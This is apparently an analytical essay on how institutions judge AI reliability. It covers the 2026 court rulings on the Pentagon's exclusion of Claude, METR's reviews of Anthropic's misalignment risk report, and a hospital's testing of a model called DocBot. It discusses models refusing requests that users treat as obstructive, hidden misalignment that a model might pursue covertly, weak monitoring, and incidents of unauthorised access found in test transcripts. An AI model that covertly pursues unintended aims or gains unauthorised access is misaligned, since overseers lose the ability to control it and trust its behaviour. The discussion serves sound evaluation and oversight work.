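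The litigation produced two differing rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It blocked the wider measures, which told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it.

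On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower measure by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) held that the department could exclude Claude from its own information systems, including those that contractors use when working for it. Neither this ruling nor Lin's was necessarily final. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government was expected to contest Lin's ruling and that Anthropic was considering its options after the appeals court's. Together, the rulings let the department stop using Claude but not punish Anthropic across the rest of its business.

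### The best case for each side

The department's best argument is that an armed force has to know, before an operation begins, that its tools will work and who can stop them. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. A commander can't wait for a supplier to interpret its contract. The department could add that Congress and the courts, which answer to the public or the Constitution, should set the limits on military force, without a private company adding its own.

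Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its limits openly and the department could buy elsewhere. Huamani notes that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. A supplier that states in advance what it will not permit is quite different from one that hides a fault in its product. The two prohibited uses could also gravely harm people outside the contract, even when those uses are lawful.

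Much of the legal disagreement is about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law the department used covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic's published restrictions fall within the law if "otherwise manipulate" covers anything a supplier does to stop a product from performing a task, but not if it covers only hidden or hostile acts like the ones listed before it. The majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk that the law covers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the term's meaning and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

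Under the broad reading, a government that disagreed with a refusal could treat almost any developer as a supply-chain risk, not just Anthropic, because most developers train their models to refuse some requests. But the narrow reading leaves a problem unsolved, since a tool that fails in an emergency does the same damage whatever its maker intended.

### Predictable, and refused anyway

The department's contract listed the two uses Anthropic would forbid, and knowing this made the department less willing to depend on Claude. Publishing the principles behind the model's training did not help either, because officials understood them and disliked them. In Lee and See's terms, the two sides disagreed about purpose, and better information about performance or process could not settle that disagreement.

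The court relied on the department's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed, so this is not a pure case of an institution rejecting a system whose behaviour it could predict. A detailed list of permitted tasks might have removed much of that uncertainty while leaving the two prohibitions in place. The department instead demanded that Anthropic drop the prohibitions, which suggests that it cared more about who had authority over the model than about its predictability.

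If Lin is right about the motive, the designation is even weaker evidence about reliability. Other institutions should not treat a label that officials applied to punish a critic as a finding about the critic's product. The appeals court rejected that account of the motive for the exclusion it reviewed. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. But the court's summary of its reasons also concerns what Claude would refuse to do, and includes no claim that Claude's answers were often wrong. A hospital choosing a model for DocBot would learn almost nothing from either ruling about how many treatment plans Claude would get right.

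A hospital could check for refusals before it signs a contract. Suppose a developer trains its model to discourage high doses of opioids. The model might do so consistently, and most customers might approve, but doctors who treat dying patients would find it obstructive. A hospital that tests DocBot only on common illnesses would discover this after the purchase, when it is harder to negotiate. If it first ran 200 old cases from its palliative ward and the model declined 30 of them, it could ask for different terms, exclude those patients from DocBot's use, or choose another model.

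The Pentagon, a far larger customer than any hospital, could not get the terms it wanted, so a smaller institution should assume it will mostly have to accept or reject a model as it is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

An institution can test for refusals by giving the model tasks from its own work. Misbehaviour that a model might conceal, or show only in rare situations, is much harder to test for. To learn about it, the institution depends on the developer's account or on outsiders with more access to the model.

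Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the developer's own account of its models, including the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model did misbehave. For the worst kind, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, Anthropic rates successful prevention as only "somewhat likely".

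METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) offered a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

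A simplified calculation explains why the reason matters as much as the verdict:

risk = P(model has harmful aims) × P(it can act on them covertly) × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first probability is 10%, the second 1% and the third 50%. The risk is then 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the second probability to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is 50 times as high, even though the model's aims and the safeguards are no worse. A customer therefore can't assume that METR's verdict on the July models applies to their successors. A verdict based on good evidence about the models' aims would stay valid for longer.

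### What the reviewers could see

METR's access has varied a great deal from one review to the next.

| METR's review, 2026 | Evidence available to METR | Anthropic's power over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: risk from automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | METR sent an original and an updated review | Risk very low, but the report's evidence did not establish it |
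| 20 October: misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| 5 November: risk from automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

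In the October review, METR could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could do little to check the evidence itself. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but none altered a conclusion. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

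Reviewing a written argument can still expose mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and wrote that without other evidence it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

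The November work was much more thorough. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The public learned less than METR did because the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted material.

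One disclosed difference shows how much a public report can leave out of the private version. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same private material, concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

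### How independent is the reviewer?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

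Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. In October, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026). This addresses part of the complaint about access, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it is willing to displease the company. But all three reviews in the table accepted that the risk was low, which is consistent both with the risk being low and with a friendly reviewer criticising the details and sparing the conclusion. More public evidence would help others tell which. Cotra (2026) argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor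 can certify accounts in private because accountants agree on how to check them. Without such agreement, a reviewer's verdict is partly a personal judgment, and other experts need the evidence to challenge it.

Outside review can also help a developer find incidents it missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR and which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. It found no other incidents of similar severity. The second search is far more reassuring than the first, but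 it could find only incidents that left the signs it was looking for, and it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

A hospital that reads "we found no serious incidents" in a developer's report should ask how the developer looked for incidents, which versions of the model the search covered, and whether anyone outside could check the finding. If an outside reviewer agrees with the developer, the hospital should ask what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could have blocked an unfavourable review. It should also read the reviewer's reasons, since they may not hold for a new version of the model.

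The hospital can't learn from any of METR's reviews whether DocBot prescribes safely for infants. The reviews concern catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work, and a model that poses no such danger could still get one dose in twenty wrong. BetterTogether has the patients' records, so it can measure DocBot's dosing error rate itself each time the model changes, without the developer's permission.
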